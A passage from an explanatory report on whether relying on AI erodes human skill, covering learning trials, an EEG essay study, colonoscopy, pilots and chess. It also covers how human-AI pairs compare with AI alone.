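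In other cases people neither gain nor lose much skill. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) compared 111 people who had AI help in a board game with 100 who did not. The group with AI finished with an average of 27 of the 64 discs, against 22 for the other group, but had no reliable advantage in later rounds played alone. Shen and Tamkin mention a similar finding about consultants without technical training who did data science with AI. The researchers who studied the consultants called the AI an "exoskeleton", because the consultants lost their extra ability when they lost access to the AI.

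The board-game players who did best with AI tended to do worse without it (a correlation of about −0.31). Using AI may have harmed their play, or weaker players may have followed the AI more closely and so gained most from it. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) has a similar ambiguity. In its logic puzzles, people who had asked for AI help later solved 3.42 items a minute alone, compared with 3.86 for those who had not. The experimenters randomised only the cost of asking, so the people who asked may have been slower to begin with.

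Together, the trials suggest that AI harms later performance most when it gives complete answers to people who are still learning. When people have to ask for the answer, or get hints instead, the average loss is small or too small to detect.

### Essays and brain recordings

*Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), an essay-writing study by Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, is often cited as evidence that AI weakens people's thinking. The researchers asked 54 people to write essays in three sessions over four months. Eighteen used ChatGPT, eighteen used a search engine and eighteen used no tools. As they wrote, the researchers recorded their brains' electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp (EEG).

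The ChatGPT users had the weakest brain connectivity, meaning that signals from different regions were less closely coordinated. They also felt the least ownership of their essays and were worst at quoting from them, according to the summary in *PAUSE* (2026). Kosmyna and colleagues called the reduced engagement "cognitive debt".

Those results all describe people while they were using different tools. A person who has AI write her essay does less work, so she would be expected to show less brain activity and to have trouble quoting sentences she didn't compose. The fourth session was the only one that tested people after the help was removed. Former ChatGPT users wrote without AI, and people who had used no tools switched to ChatGPT. Only eighteen people took part, split between the two groups.

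Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*, calculate that a study of this kind would need about 159 participants to detect a medium-sized effect reliably. A simple comparison of two groups of eighteen has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is nearly a full standard deviation (*d* of about 0.95), which is larger than any effect in the fraction, reading or programming trials. The final session had even less statistical power. It also reused essay topics that participants had already written about and had no group that kept using the same tool, so practice with the topic could have affected the results.

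The brain measurements also have problems. The researchers counted a connection as significant if it was stronger in one group than in another. Stanković and colleagues point out that this count does not measure how strong a group's connections are overall, and that in one frequency band the ChatGPT group had more significant connections than the group with no tools. The study may have involved up to 1,000 statistical analyses. That number would produce many chance findings unless the researchers corrected for it, and it is unclear how consistently they did.

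The search-engine group quoted its essays as well as the group with no tools, though it should have done somewhat worse if handing over more work always built up more cognitive debt. The paper also contradicts itself about the final session. Its results section reports that the former ChatGPT users quoted more accurately than the other group, but its discussion reports the opposite.

Stanković and colleagues praise the study for starting important research and collecting a valuable dataset. On present evidence, the study supports the modest claim that people engage less with an essay when ChatGPT helps write it, but it does not establish that AI causes lasting changes in the brain.

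### A recommended move or a warning to think

Researchers can use chess to test experts because AI plays it far better than any person and a computer can score every move. Poulidis, Ge and colleagues had about 300 players from 55 countries, including 36 with official master titles, play full games. In some games, the AI showed players the best move at certain critical moments. In others, it marked these moments as important without recommending a move, and in the rest, players had no help.

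Players who received the recommended move played that move well, but they made more mistakes and took longer to decide on the moves that followed. The warning improved the immediate move less, but players who received it also did better on the moves after it. Over whole games, either kind of help was better than none.

Poulidis and colleagues call the pattern the "uncharted waters" effect. The researchers think the recommendation reduced players' effort and interrupted their train of thought. Another possible explanation is that a player who follows a move she would not have found may land in a position she does not understand, and would struggle there however hard she had been thinking.

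In either case, the loss appeared within a single game, so the players had not forgotten how to play chess. The finding still matters for anyone who has to take over from an AI halfway through a task. A minister who lets an AI choose the first three steps of a negotiation may find the fourth harder than if she had chosen the first three herself.

### What protects skill, and what it costs

The best-tested protection is to give hints instead of answers. The Turkish trial randomly assigned students to a tutoring chatbot, so its result is much more reliable than comparisons between people who chose how to use AI. In Liu's second trial, participants who said they had asked for hints solved 76% of the test problems, about the same as the comparison group's 77%, while those who had asked for answers solved 65%. But participants who had barely used the AI solved 89%, even though they, like the comparison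 group, had worked essentially alone. The groups must therefore have differed in ability or motivation as well as in how they used AI, despite similar pretest scores.

Hints take longer to use than full answers. In Shen and Tamkin's study, programmers who had the assistant write everything finished in 19.5 minutes, while the three groups who stayed engaged and still learned took 22 to 24 minutes, or 13% to 23% longer, though the samples were small. Withholding answers altogether can cause other problems. Maier and colleagues cite research in which it discouraged weaker learners and made them more dependent on the system, and other work in which people got around the restriction when an unrestricted assistant was available.

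Many teachers would suggest attempting a problem before asking for help. This fits long-standing research in which people remembered answers better when they had produced them than when they had read them. Shen and Tamkin similarly credit their comparison group's better scores to the errors those programmers ran into and fixed alone. *Designing Against Deskilling* recommends that learning assistants let people try first, but the trial didn't test this separately, and neither did the others described here. Trying first would take time, and people might act on their mistakes before checking them.

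That trial tested metacognitive feedback, information that helps people notice how they are thinking and learning. In August 2026, Maier and colleagues divided 704 adults in the United Kingdom into five groups. After each practice problem, some participants saw a short message about how they had just used the assistant, what that meant for their practice, and what to watch for in their understanding. The message did not tell them to use AI less. Others earned fewer points for a correct answer the more help they had asked for, and one group got both the message and the points scheme.

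| Group | Practice problems correct | Practice problems with a full answer requested | Test problems correct | Mental effort in practice (out of 9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 68% | – | 65% | 7.6 |
| AI only | 77% | 18% | 62% | 7.6 |
| AI with feedback | 79% | 13% | 67% | 7.2 |
| AI with points scheme | 74% | 15% | 58% | 7.8 |
| AI with both | 78% | 10% | 64% | 7.5 |

Feedback raised test scores by 5 percentage points without the points scheme and by 6 with it, or about a third of a question on the six-question test. The researchers had preregistered a prediction that scores would improve, and the effect was significant on a one-sided test of that prediction (*p* = 0.03). The stricter two-sided interval just includes zero, so the result needs repeating.

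The feedback worked mainly by making people less likely to ask for full answers on consecutive problems. About as many people asked for at least one full answer with feedback as without it. But after asking for one, people with feedback asked for another on the next problem 56% of the time, compared with 70% for people without it. The feedback did not lower immediate accuracy or increase reported effort, and the only extra time it took was for reading a message after each problem. The points scheme reduced overall use of the assistant, but it did not significantly change how often people asked for full answers or how well they did on the test.

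People who had AI and feedback did only about as well on the test as those who had never had AI. The feedback may have protected learning, but AI did not clearly add to it. Other designs might do better, since Maier and colleagues cite a trial in which students learned more from an AI tutor built on good teaching practice than from an active-learning class.

For experts, the chess warnings offer another kind of protection. Strong players got over 70% of the immediate benefit of a recommended move from the warning alone, and they played better afterwards. Novices gained much less, because knowing that a moment matters doesn't help much if they can't find a good move. Poulidis and colleagues add that a direct recommendation is better when there is no time to think, as when two aircraft are about to collide. On the island, an AI system could flag an assumption in an experienced ecologist's model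 for her to recheck, but a new recruit might need hints about what was wrong with it.

### From fractions to judgement

Most of these tests took place minutes after people lost access to the AI. Liu and colleagues say they don't know whether the effect would last for hours or days, or whether daily use would make it grow or fade. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) also cautions that the mathematics, reading and programming trials do not by themselves establish lasting skill loss.

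Limited evidence suggests that some losses last longer. Liu and colleagues cite a randomised trial by Barcaui (2025) in which undergraduates who had used ChatGPT for coursework did worse on a later test of what they remembered. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* followed students on a commercial learning platform for almost three years after ChatGPT's release and also found weaker knowledge. However, it did not assign anyone to use AI, so other changes in those years could have contributed.

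A single early test also can't show where a decline will stop. Suppose an ecologist has lost 6% of her skill after a month. She might stay at 94%. Or, if she delegates half her work and Caosun and Aral's equation holds with a speed of 0.12 a month, she might eventually fall to 50%. A second test a month later would help distinguish these cases, because she would still be at 94% if the decline had stopped but at about 89% if she were heading for 50%. To learn how easily she could recover, the ministry would then have to let her work alone for a while and test her again.

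The participants were mostly learners, or adults doing tasks outside their jobs. The main exceptions were chess masters and working programmers, though the programmers were learning something new. Evidence of skill loss among experienced professionals comes mainly from observational studies, such as one of doctors who perform colonoscopies.

Every task except the essays also had a known answer or an agreed score, so applying the results to strategy or ethics is an inference. It has some support, because the losses appeared in reading and programming as well as arithmetic, and the likely cause, missed practice, is not specific to any of them. If an AI always weighs two bad options for an official, she will probably not get better at doing it herself.

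Practice works well in these experiments partly because people quickly find out whether they were right. In Liu's fraction trials, anyone who gave a wrong answer saw the correct solution immediately. A minister who chooses between the mosquitoes and the bats may never find out whether she chose well, so she may learn less from deciding alone than a student learns from a fraction problem. If so, she would lose less by leaving the decision to AI than the trials suggest. But she might also lose something the trials don't measure, such as the habit of asking whose interests a plan has left out, so more fraction trials wouldn't settle how much she would lose overall.

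A ministry could study its own staff by giving AI to a random half of its ecologists and having independent experts mark arguments that both halves write without it every few months, but it would need far more ecologists than it has. Each group would need about 30 people for an 80% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one on the programmers (*d* = 0.74), and nearly 400 for an effect as small as the one in Liu's second trial (*d* = 0.20). Several governments would have to pool their staff, and start before most of those staff relied on AI.

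## Skill loss observed in medicine, aviation and other work

Colonoscopy is one of the few jobs in which researchers can track experts' unaided skill over time without a special test, because clinics record what each doctor finds. The doctor passes a camera through the bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. A doctor's adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Patients of doctors with high rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later.

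At the end of 2021, four Polish clinics began using an AI system that marks suspected growths on the doctor's screen during colonoscopies. As part of a trial, the system came on automatically on some days and stayed off on others. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared only examinations done without AI, from roughly three months before the system arrived and three months after.

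All nineteen doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged nearly 28 years' experience. Before AI was introduced, they found an adenoma in 28.4% of patients (226 of 795). Afterwards, on days without AI, they found one in 22.4% (145 of 648), a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). If lost skill caused the fall, the doctors missed an adenoma in about six of every hundred patients that they would have found a few months earlier.

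*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study. The case that AI causes deskilling in clinical work therefore depends heavily on whether skill loss explains that study's results.

### Other explanations for the fall

The patients differed between the two periods. The later group had more men (45% against 38%), who have more adenomas than women, but it was also slightly younger, and younger people have far fewer. Adjusting for sex and age made little difference, and the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower in the later period. But researchers can adjust only for recorded differences, and in more than a third of cases the records gave no reason for the examination. Poland also suspended its national screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the clinics gave the freed appointments to people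 on their waiting lists. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, thinks unrecorded differences between the groups probably remain.

The study also lacks data on withdrawal time, the minutes a doctor spends inspecting the bowel while drawing the camera back out. Doctors who hurry miss more, and these doctors had reason to hurry because they did 1,382 examinations in the second period, including those with AI, compared with 795 in the first. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggests that the heavier workload could explain the result.

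If workload caused the decline, the doctors should also have done worse when they used AI, and they may have. With AI, they found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, a smaller share than they had found without it a few months earlier, though the difference could be due to chance. The same figures would also appear if the doctors had lost skill and AI made up for only part of the loss, so they can't show which explanation is correct.

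The study included only nineteen doctors, and a few of them had a large effect on the average. The five women's rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the fourteen men's fell only from 25.2% to 22.4%, a change that could be due to chance. If the five women had kept their earlier rate, the overall rate would have been 26.4%, so they account for about two-thirds of the fall. The two clinics with the highest initial rates also had the largest falls. Budzyń and colleagues accept that this could be regression to the mean, the tendency of an unusually good period to be followed by an ordinary one.

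Critics also note that none of the study's other measures fell significantly. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) calls this hard to reconcile with genuine skill loss, but the objection is weaker than it looks. The number of adenomas per examination fell by 20%, from 0.54 to 0.43, almost exactly the same proportion as the detection rate. The drop missed significance because the count varies so much from patient to patient. Advanced adenomas, the more dangerous ones, stayed level at about 0.06 per examination, but they are so rare that the margin of error includes a fall of nearly half.

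Unaided detection did fall at all four clinics, and for most of the doctors, soon after AI was introduced, but the cause is still uncertain. In their reply to letters about the study, Budzyń and two of his co-authors say it was meant to generate hypotheses.

Lack of practice is an unlikely cause, because these doctors had hardly stopped using their skill. They did 795 examinations without AI in the first period and 648 in the second, and the second count excludes the first 100 examinations at each clinic after AI arrived. Osmani also points out that three months is very little time to lose a skill someone has used for 28 years.

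A change of habit fits the facts better. Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less when AI was marking growths for them, and another in which people reading breast scans found less when they expected AI support. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter with the same title as the study, describe a more benign possibility, which they call skill reallocation. A doctor who can count on the AI to spot growths may focus instead on exposing hidden folds of the bowel or deciding what to do about a growth. That would do no harm while the AI was on, but when she next worked without it, she might carry on as though it were still checking the screen.

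Whichever explanation is right, the study raises a problem for anyone measuring what AI adds. In the second period AI seemed to help, since the rate was 25.3% with it and 22.4% without it. Compared with the doctors' own earlier rate, it seemed not to help at all. The manager in Caosun and Aral's model made the mistake of comparing the ecologist's work with and without AI after she had already lost her skill. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that randomised trials may have exaggerated the benefits of AI in the same way, if their comparison groups included doctors who had grown used to it. Zhou replies that nobody can know this without checking the design of each trial.

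### Later studies in Norway and Japan

If the Polish doctors had changed only their habits, their performance should recover once the AI is permanently removed. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) tested something close to this in a Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*. They followed thirteen doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies at three clinics. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted patients in whom the doctor found at least one polyp of five millimetres or more (a polyp is a growth on the bowel wall that may or may not be an adenoma).

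| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six with more than 1,000 earlier colonoscopies | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven with 100 to 1,000 | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly worse after the AI was removed. Three of the experienced doctors got worse and three got better. Pedersen and colleagues note that the Polish doctors were switching between AI and unaided work from day to day, while the doctors in their own study had stopped using AI altogether. They suggest that any deskilling may wear off.

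The trial is larger than the Polish study and follows each doctor through every stage, but its margin of error doesn't rule out a moderate loss of about five points among the experienced doctors. These doctors also got no measurable benefit from the AI, and some doctors disliked its sound signal, so they may never have relied on it enough to lose skill.

Okumura and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, found no decline in skill among 53 doctors at a single Japanese centre over three years. As in Poland, the doctors worked both with and without AI. The study compared 4,712 colonoscopies, half of them done with AI. Doctors who had been good at finding adenomas kept improving even when they worked without AI, and the weaker ones stayed about the same. But doctors may improve over three years for many other reasons, which could hide a small loss of skill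 from using AI.

Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, point out that doctors in the Japanese data found invasive cancer more than twice as often without AI as with it. They suspect that the AI distracts doctors with trivial growths. In the *Reply to Henry and East*, Okumura's group answers that the cancers averaged about two centimetres across, too large for the AI to make much difference, and that the two groups of patients probably differed in some unmeasured way. Such a difference would also weaken the group's own finding about skill, because the patients examined without AI may have been sicker and had more to find.

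These results suggest that experienced doctors are unlikely to suffer a large, lasting loss of skill, at least when the tool marks a spot and leaves the judgement to them. Such a tool is more like the chess warnings that helped strong players than a chatbot that writes the whole answer. An ecologist is in a similar position to these doctors if the AI flags a doubtful assumption, but not if it builds the entire model.

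### What workers say about themselves

Few other jobs produce such convenient records, so most of the evidence comes from asking people. Researchers from Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University surveyed 319 knowledge workers about 936 occasions on which they had used generative AI. Margondai and colleagues report that people with more confidence in the AI said they did less critical thinking. This finding concerns effort on particular tasks. Someone may check the AI's work less because she has become lazy or because she has learned that it is reliable at that kind of work, and neither reason shows how well she would do without it.

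*AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) comes closer to measuring change because it surveyed people in three waves. The share who treated AI as normal for regular work rose from 19.0% to 65.2%. By the third wave, participants consulted AI on 74.0% of difficult problems. The paper describes a "deskilling phenomenon", but its evidence includes ratings of confidence. In the third wave, participants' confidence was 63.6% for solving complex problems alone and 59.1% for checking the AI's answers to them. The paper also reports that confidence about such problems had been low throughout, which is a reason to doubt that people had lost any skill.

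People can easily misjudge their own skill. A programmer who watches an AI finish in a minute what takes her an hour may think less of herself without having become any worse. The opposite mistake, overlooking a real decline, is at least as likely. *Investigating Writing Professionals' Relationships with Generative AI* (2026) warns that professionals may not know how far their skill has decayed, and that they often downplay it because admitting it is embarrassing. The Turkish students who expected no harm from their chatbot also made this mistake.

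Interviews are better at showing what to test. In *From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (2026), professionals described getting rusty at planning by hand and checking quality. One physicist said of working with the AI, "[I] sometimes doubt myself even when I disagree." An expert with such doubts might keep all her skill yet be no use as a check on the AI, because she would give way whenever they disagreed. Participants also recalled near-misses they had not previously connected with fading skill. A ministry could look for both fading skill and deference to the AI by recording when its ecologists disagree with it, whether they give way, and who turns out to be right.

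In a June 2026 survey of American health workers, 77% of physicians and 70% of nurses feared losing skills by relying too much on AI, according to *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026). These figures may help a hospital persuade its staff to practise, but they don't measure whether anyone has lost skills.

The field evidence about programmers is also limited. Margondai and colleagues found only programmers' own reports and industry data on the code they produce. Changes in that code may show how programmers work with AI, but not what they would do alone, because they wrote it with AI. The small Trio experiment remains better evidence of how programmers perform without AI.

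Accountants provide a clearer case of skill loss, though the software they used was not AI. Lenharo describes a 2018 study by Tapani Rinta-Kahila and colleagues of accountants who had used an automated accounting system for more than a decade. When they no longer had the system, they found that they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. Unlike the Polish doctors, they had gone years without practice, and they noticed the loss only when they needed the skills.

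### Pilots

Airlines have used automation for much longer than clinics have, and researchers can test pilots safely in simulators. In 2014, Stephen Casner and colleagues had sixteen airline pilots fly a simulated Boeing 747 with different amounts of automation. Even pilots who said they rarely practised could still read their instruments and control the aircraft by hand. The pilots had more trouble with the mental tasks that automation normally handled, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, working out the next step, and recognising that an instrument had failed. Those whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying did worse at these tasks.

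In their reply, Budzyń and colleagues cite a different aviation study and say that heavy automation has diminished pilots' manual skills. In that 2016 study, pilots flew a landing approach by hand in a simulator, and those who had practised recently flew more accurately. The two findings are compatible if pilots who seldom fly by hand can still land the aircraft but fly less precisely.

The loss that Casner found, in pilots' ability to follow a changing situation, matters more for judgement than a loss of manual skill would. People keep well-learned movements, such as riding a bicycle, for a long time. But a pilot has to follow the situation afresh on every flight, and she can't if she hasn't been paying attention. Something similar may hold for an ecologist who has let an AI run her models. She might still know how to build one but not know which of this year's forecasts rest on bad data.

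The crash of Air France flight 447 shows how deadly such confusion can be. On 1 June 2009, ice blocked the airliner's speed sensors over the Atlantic and the autopilot disconnected. A co-pilot pulled the nose up until the wings lost lift. The crew never understood that the aircraft had stalled, although a stall warning sounded repeatedly. About four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, the plane hit the sea, killing all 228 people on board.

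The French investigators' findings suggest that the crash, often cited as a case of deskilling, was closer to never-skilling. The co-pilots had not been trained to fly by hand at high altitude, where an airliner responds differently, or to handle unreliable speed readings there, so they had no such skills to lose. A single accident also can't show that automation makes flying more dangerous overall, and airline travel became much safer during the decades in which automation spread. But the automation disconnected when the task was hardest, which shows why its average reliability is a poor guide to how much skill people need to take over.

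### Satellite navigation, calculators and basic capacities

Satellite navigation may weaken spatial memory, an ability broader than any one professional skill. Louisa Dahmani and Véronique Bohbot reported in 2020 that people who relied on GPS more had worse spatial memory when they had to find their way without it, and that their memory declined more steeply over the next three years. But they retested only thirteen people and did not assign anyone to use GPS, so people whose sense of direction was already fading might have turned to it more.

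The results for calculators are much more reassuring. Margondai and colleagues describe two reviews, covering 79 and 54 classroom studies, which found that students who used calculators generally became better at calculation and problem-solving. The older review, by Ray Hembree and Donald Dessart in 1986, covered calculators used alongside ordinary teaching. It found that sustained use seemed to harm basic skills only in the fourth grade, when American children are nine or ten. Calculators therefore appear to have helped pupils who were still learning to do the sums themselves, but may have hurt some who used them at the wrong stage.

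Adults have since given up some kinds of arithmetic without obvious harm. Few people can still work out a square root on paper, and almost nobody needs to. Calculators are cheap enough that anyone can keep a spare, they rarely fail, and a person with a rough sense of numbers will notice most typing mistakes. An AI that advises on gene drives has none of these advantages. The island may depend on a single supplier, and nobody will have a rough sense of the right answer unless an ecologist has maintained one.

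General fears that technology damages people's minds have found little support so far. Margondai and colleagues describe a combined analysis of 57 studies with more than 400,000 older adults, in which users of everyday digital technology had a substantially lower risk of cognitive impairment. They also note that parts of a famous 2011 finding, that people remember information less well when they expect to be able to look it up later, have repeatedly failed to replicate. An alarming early result about AI could also fail to replicate.

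The analysis of older adults also has limits. Healthy people take up new technology more easily, so it would look protective even if it had no effect. Most of the people studied had also finished their education long before they owned a computer. The finding is strong evidence against a general weakening of the mind, but it provides little evidence about particular skills, such as navigating by map.

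Generative AI might weaken people's cognitive skills in a way that older tools did not, because it can compose arguments and plans, while older tools took over storage and calculation. Margondai and colleagues treat this as a plausible hypothesis with limited support. It would be rash to assume from the example of calculators that people can hand over reasoning as safely as long division. Still, given the long record of harmless tools, the burden of proof is on those who predict a general decline.

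### Beginners

The Polish study followed people who had learned their trade before the AI was introduced, which could make its findings misleading for a reason Bainbridge described in 1983. She warned that automated plants were often overseen by people who had once run them by hand, and that the next generation would not have those skills. An organisation might see its experts cope well whenever the automation failed, conclude that its staff needed no special training, and discover its mistake only when those experts retired.

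*AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, describes deskilling as easier to remedy than never-skilling, at least in principle, because an institution can restore the practice it has taken away. Never-skilling is also harder to measure, because the proper comparison is with how skilled a beginner would have become if she had trained without AI.

The Norwegian trial shows how hard that comparison is to make. The inexperienced doctors found more polyps while the AI was on, and Pedersen and colleagues recommend giving it to trainees first because they gain most. Afterwards, the trainees did about as well as before they had used it, once the researchers had adjusted for differences between patients. But an average of about seventeen months had passed between the first stage and the last, and trainees might expect to improve in that time. No comparison group trained without AI, so nobody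 can tell whether these doctors had already reached their limit or had missed some learning. The result is even less certain because three of the seven did 25 or fewer examinations in the last stage.

*The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) retrospectively compared the independent work of six doctors, some of whom had trained with AI and some without. Those who had trained with AI did better. They may have learned from it what subtle growths look like, as they would from an older colleague pointing at the screen. But with only six doctors, one talented trainee could have produced the same result.

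Two gastroenterologists, Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov, however, argue in a letter about the Polish study that trainees may learn to look for the AI's markings instead of for polyps, and so never develop the systematic search that the best doctors use. They also worry about flat growths called serrated lesions, which AI may not help doctors to find. If they are right, a trainee could score well on growths that the AI detects well but still miss others. A fair test would therefore need to include cases that the AI tends to miss.

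Beginners may be harder for employers to protect than experienced staff. Rinta-Kahila expects AI to take over the basic tasks on which programmers, accountants and lawyers used to start their careers. A senior accountant who has forgotten a routine task can probably relearn it with some practice, because she remembers what it was for. A junior accountant who never did the task may not know which questions to ask when the figures look wrong.

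### Keeping skills that people rarely use

Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short time in every shift, or giving them practice in a simulator if that was impossible. Airlines do both. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration encouraged them to let pilots fly by hand more often on ordinary flights, when conditions allowed. Later that year it issued new training rules that, among other things, required airlines to train pilots in simulators to recover from a full stall. The agency estimated that the rules would cost roughly $270 million to $350 million and bring benefits worth nearly twice as much.

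Crews can practise rare emergencies repeatedly in a simulator without endangering anyone, but this works only if the practice covers the skills they are likely to lose. Casner's results suggest that pilots who fly by hand while the computer still shows them where they are and what comes next are practising a skill they have probably kept.

In the 2000s, the US Navy stopped teaching officers celestial navigation, which means working out a ship's position from the sun and stars. It resumed the training in the 2010s for fear that an enemy might jam or hack satellite signals. A good navigator with a sextant can fix a ship's position to within a mile or two, while GPS is accurate to a few metres. Celestial navigation is still worth having as a backup, because accuracy of a mile or two is enough to avoid getting lost on the open ocean. The skill was easy to revive because textbooks and experienced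 navigators still existed.

Doctors have now proposed similar programmes. Van de Sande and colleagues want hospitals to schedule "AI-off practice", in ordinary work or in simulation, and to track each doctor's results with and without AI separately. Levartovsky and Kopylov suggest regular sessions without AI for trainees.

Practising without AI on real patients means missing some adenomas. Zhou cites a combined analysis of 44 randomised trials in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of patients with AI and 36.7% without it. At those rates, switching the AI off for one day in ten would mean missing an adenoma in about eight of every thousand patients. Suppose that this practice prevented the entire six-point fall seen in Poland, and that the skill mattered only when the AI was unavailable. The practice would then prevent more misses than it caused only if the AI was unavailable on more than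 about one day in eight, and few hospitals would tolerate such an unreliable system.

The case for practicing without AI is stronger if skilled doctors also notice what the AI misses on ordinary days, since the practice would then help every patient. It is also stronger where AI adds little. At Zhou's own clinic in California, doctors found adenomas in 40.1% of patients with AI and 41.8% without it, so a day without AI would not have reduced detection. A hospital can avoid withholding AI from patients by having doctors practice on simulators or recorded examinations, as long as the skill they learn there carries over to real patients.

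The Polish figures also suggest that switching the AI off for some patients may not be enough to preserve doctors' skills. The doctors were already working without it on nearly half their patients, and their unaided detection still fell. If the cause was a habit of waiting for the machine, asking doctors to search the screen themselves before the markings appear may help more than adding days without AI. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that future trials test such methods, which psychologists call cognitive forcing.

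The island's ministry could try the same thing with little extra work. On perhaps one survey in ten, each ecologist would write down her own forecast before opening the AI's, and the ministry would keep both. The minister would still see the AI's forecast before deciding, so no one would be worse off. Unlike the accountants' employer, the ministry would after a few years have a record of its staff's unaided work that began before most of any skill loss could have happened.

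## Human, AI and joint judgement compared where outcomes can be scored

Once the ministry has a few years of paired forecasts, it can check whether its ecologists still improve on the AI. Psychologists asked much the same question about simple statistical formulas long before modern AI. In 1954 Paul Meehl compared the formulas' predictions with those of clinicians, such as whether a prisoner would reoffend. In nearly all of about twenty studies, the formula did at least as well. In 2000 William Grove and colleagues repeated the comparison with 136 studies from medicine and psychology. The formula was clearly better in 63, the experts in 8, and the rest were roughly even. More experienced experts did no better against the formulas, and experts did relatively worse when they had interviewed the person.

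Meehl also described a case in which a person should overrule a formula. The formula gives a 90% chance that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight, but an observer knows that he has just broken his leg. The formula doesn't account for broken legs because they are too rare. But Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl warned in 1989 that experts who are allowed to overrule a formula find too many exceptions and make more wrong corrections than right ones.

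An AI system that reads news and case notes will know many of the unusual facts that a statistical formula leaves out, such as the broken leg in Meehl's example, provided somebody has written them down. An ecologist therefore has a smaller advantage over the AI than Meehl's observer had over the formula. She may still have seen something before anyone recorded it, such as the fig trees failing to fruit this year.

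### Pairs against the better partner

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the two together did better than people alone (Hedges' *g* = 0.64, which can be read like Cohen's *d*) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (*g* = −0.23).

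The average combines two opposite results. When people were better than the AI, the pair did better than either alone (*g* = 0.46), but when the AI was better, the pair did worse than the AI alone (*g* = −0.54). In one set of experiments, people used an AI that was right 73% of the time on each of two tasks. At identifying birds, people alone scored 81% and the pairs 90%. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone scored 55% and the pairs 69%, so the pairs would have done better if people had accepted every answer the AI gave. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI.

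Comparing a human-AI pair with the better of the two working alone is a demanding test, because it assumes that someone knows in advance which is better. The minister might not know, but once a ministry has the scores, it has little excuse for using a pair that does worse than the human or the AI alone.

Most of those experiments used older and simpler AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find the papers and extract the numbers. By October 2026 they had results from 420 papers. The pairs again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than the better partner alone (*g* = −0.35). This shortfall looks larger than in 2024, but the margins of error overlap heavily, and it shrinks to −0.20 without the outlying experiments. The new figures do show that more capable AI has not, on average, eliminated the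 shortfall.

Only 54 of the 451 experiments measured the AI alone. The other 397 can show whether AI helped people, but not whether people working with AI did better than the AI would have done alone. The analysis covers only peer-reviewed work, which lags behind the newest models, and people checked only 30 papers at each stage.

In the newer experiments, human-AI pairs did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task. Only three experiments in the 2024 analysis divided the work in advance, and their average gain could have been due to chance. Neither result proves that dividing the work causes the improvement, because the experiments that divided it may have differed from the rest in other ways.

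### Doctors

In a 2024 trial that Margondai and colleagues describe, doctors who diagnosed written cases with GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, and doctors without it had a median score of 74%. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. A later trial by many of the same researchers, published in 2025, tested treatment decisions instead of diagnosis. Doctors with GPT-4 scored about 6.5 percentage points higher than doctors without it, and about the same as GPT-4 alone.

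The gap was much larger in another 2025 study, in which a system that coordinated several AI models correctly diagnosed 80% to 85.5% of 304 published cases, while 21 doctors averaged 20%. But Margondai et al. point out that the doctors were generalists who could not use search engines or ask colleagues, that the cases were unusually hard, and that people with a commercial interest in the system ran the study.

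Written cases also favour AI because somebody has already examined the patient, chosen which facts matter and written them down. A doctor reading the case can't notice for herself that the patient is frightened or can't climb onto the couch. These trials therefore test reasoning from recorded facts, where AI is strong, and leave out most of the situations in which a doctor might notice an unusual fact that should change the judgement.

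The hardest part of using an AI can be giving it the facts. In a 2025 trial by Andrew Bean and colleagues, chatbots working alone named a relevant condition in about 95% of written cases. Members of the public who consulted the same chatbots about those cases named one less than 35% of the time, no better than people without the chatbots. That trial and the two GPT-4 trials used models that are now old, so they don't show how doctors and patients would do with the models of late 2026.

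### Forecasters

Forecasting competitions are a cleaner test, because nobody knows the outcomes when entrants submit their forecasts. The forecasting platform Metaculus pits teams of AI forecasting bots against its best human forecasters, whom it calls Pros. In February, Metaculus (2026) projected that AI would overtake the Pros by mid-2027.

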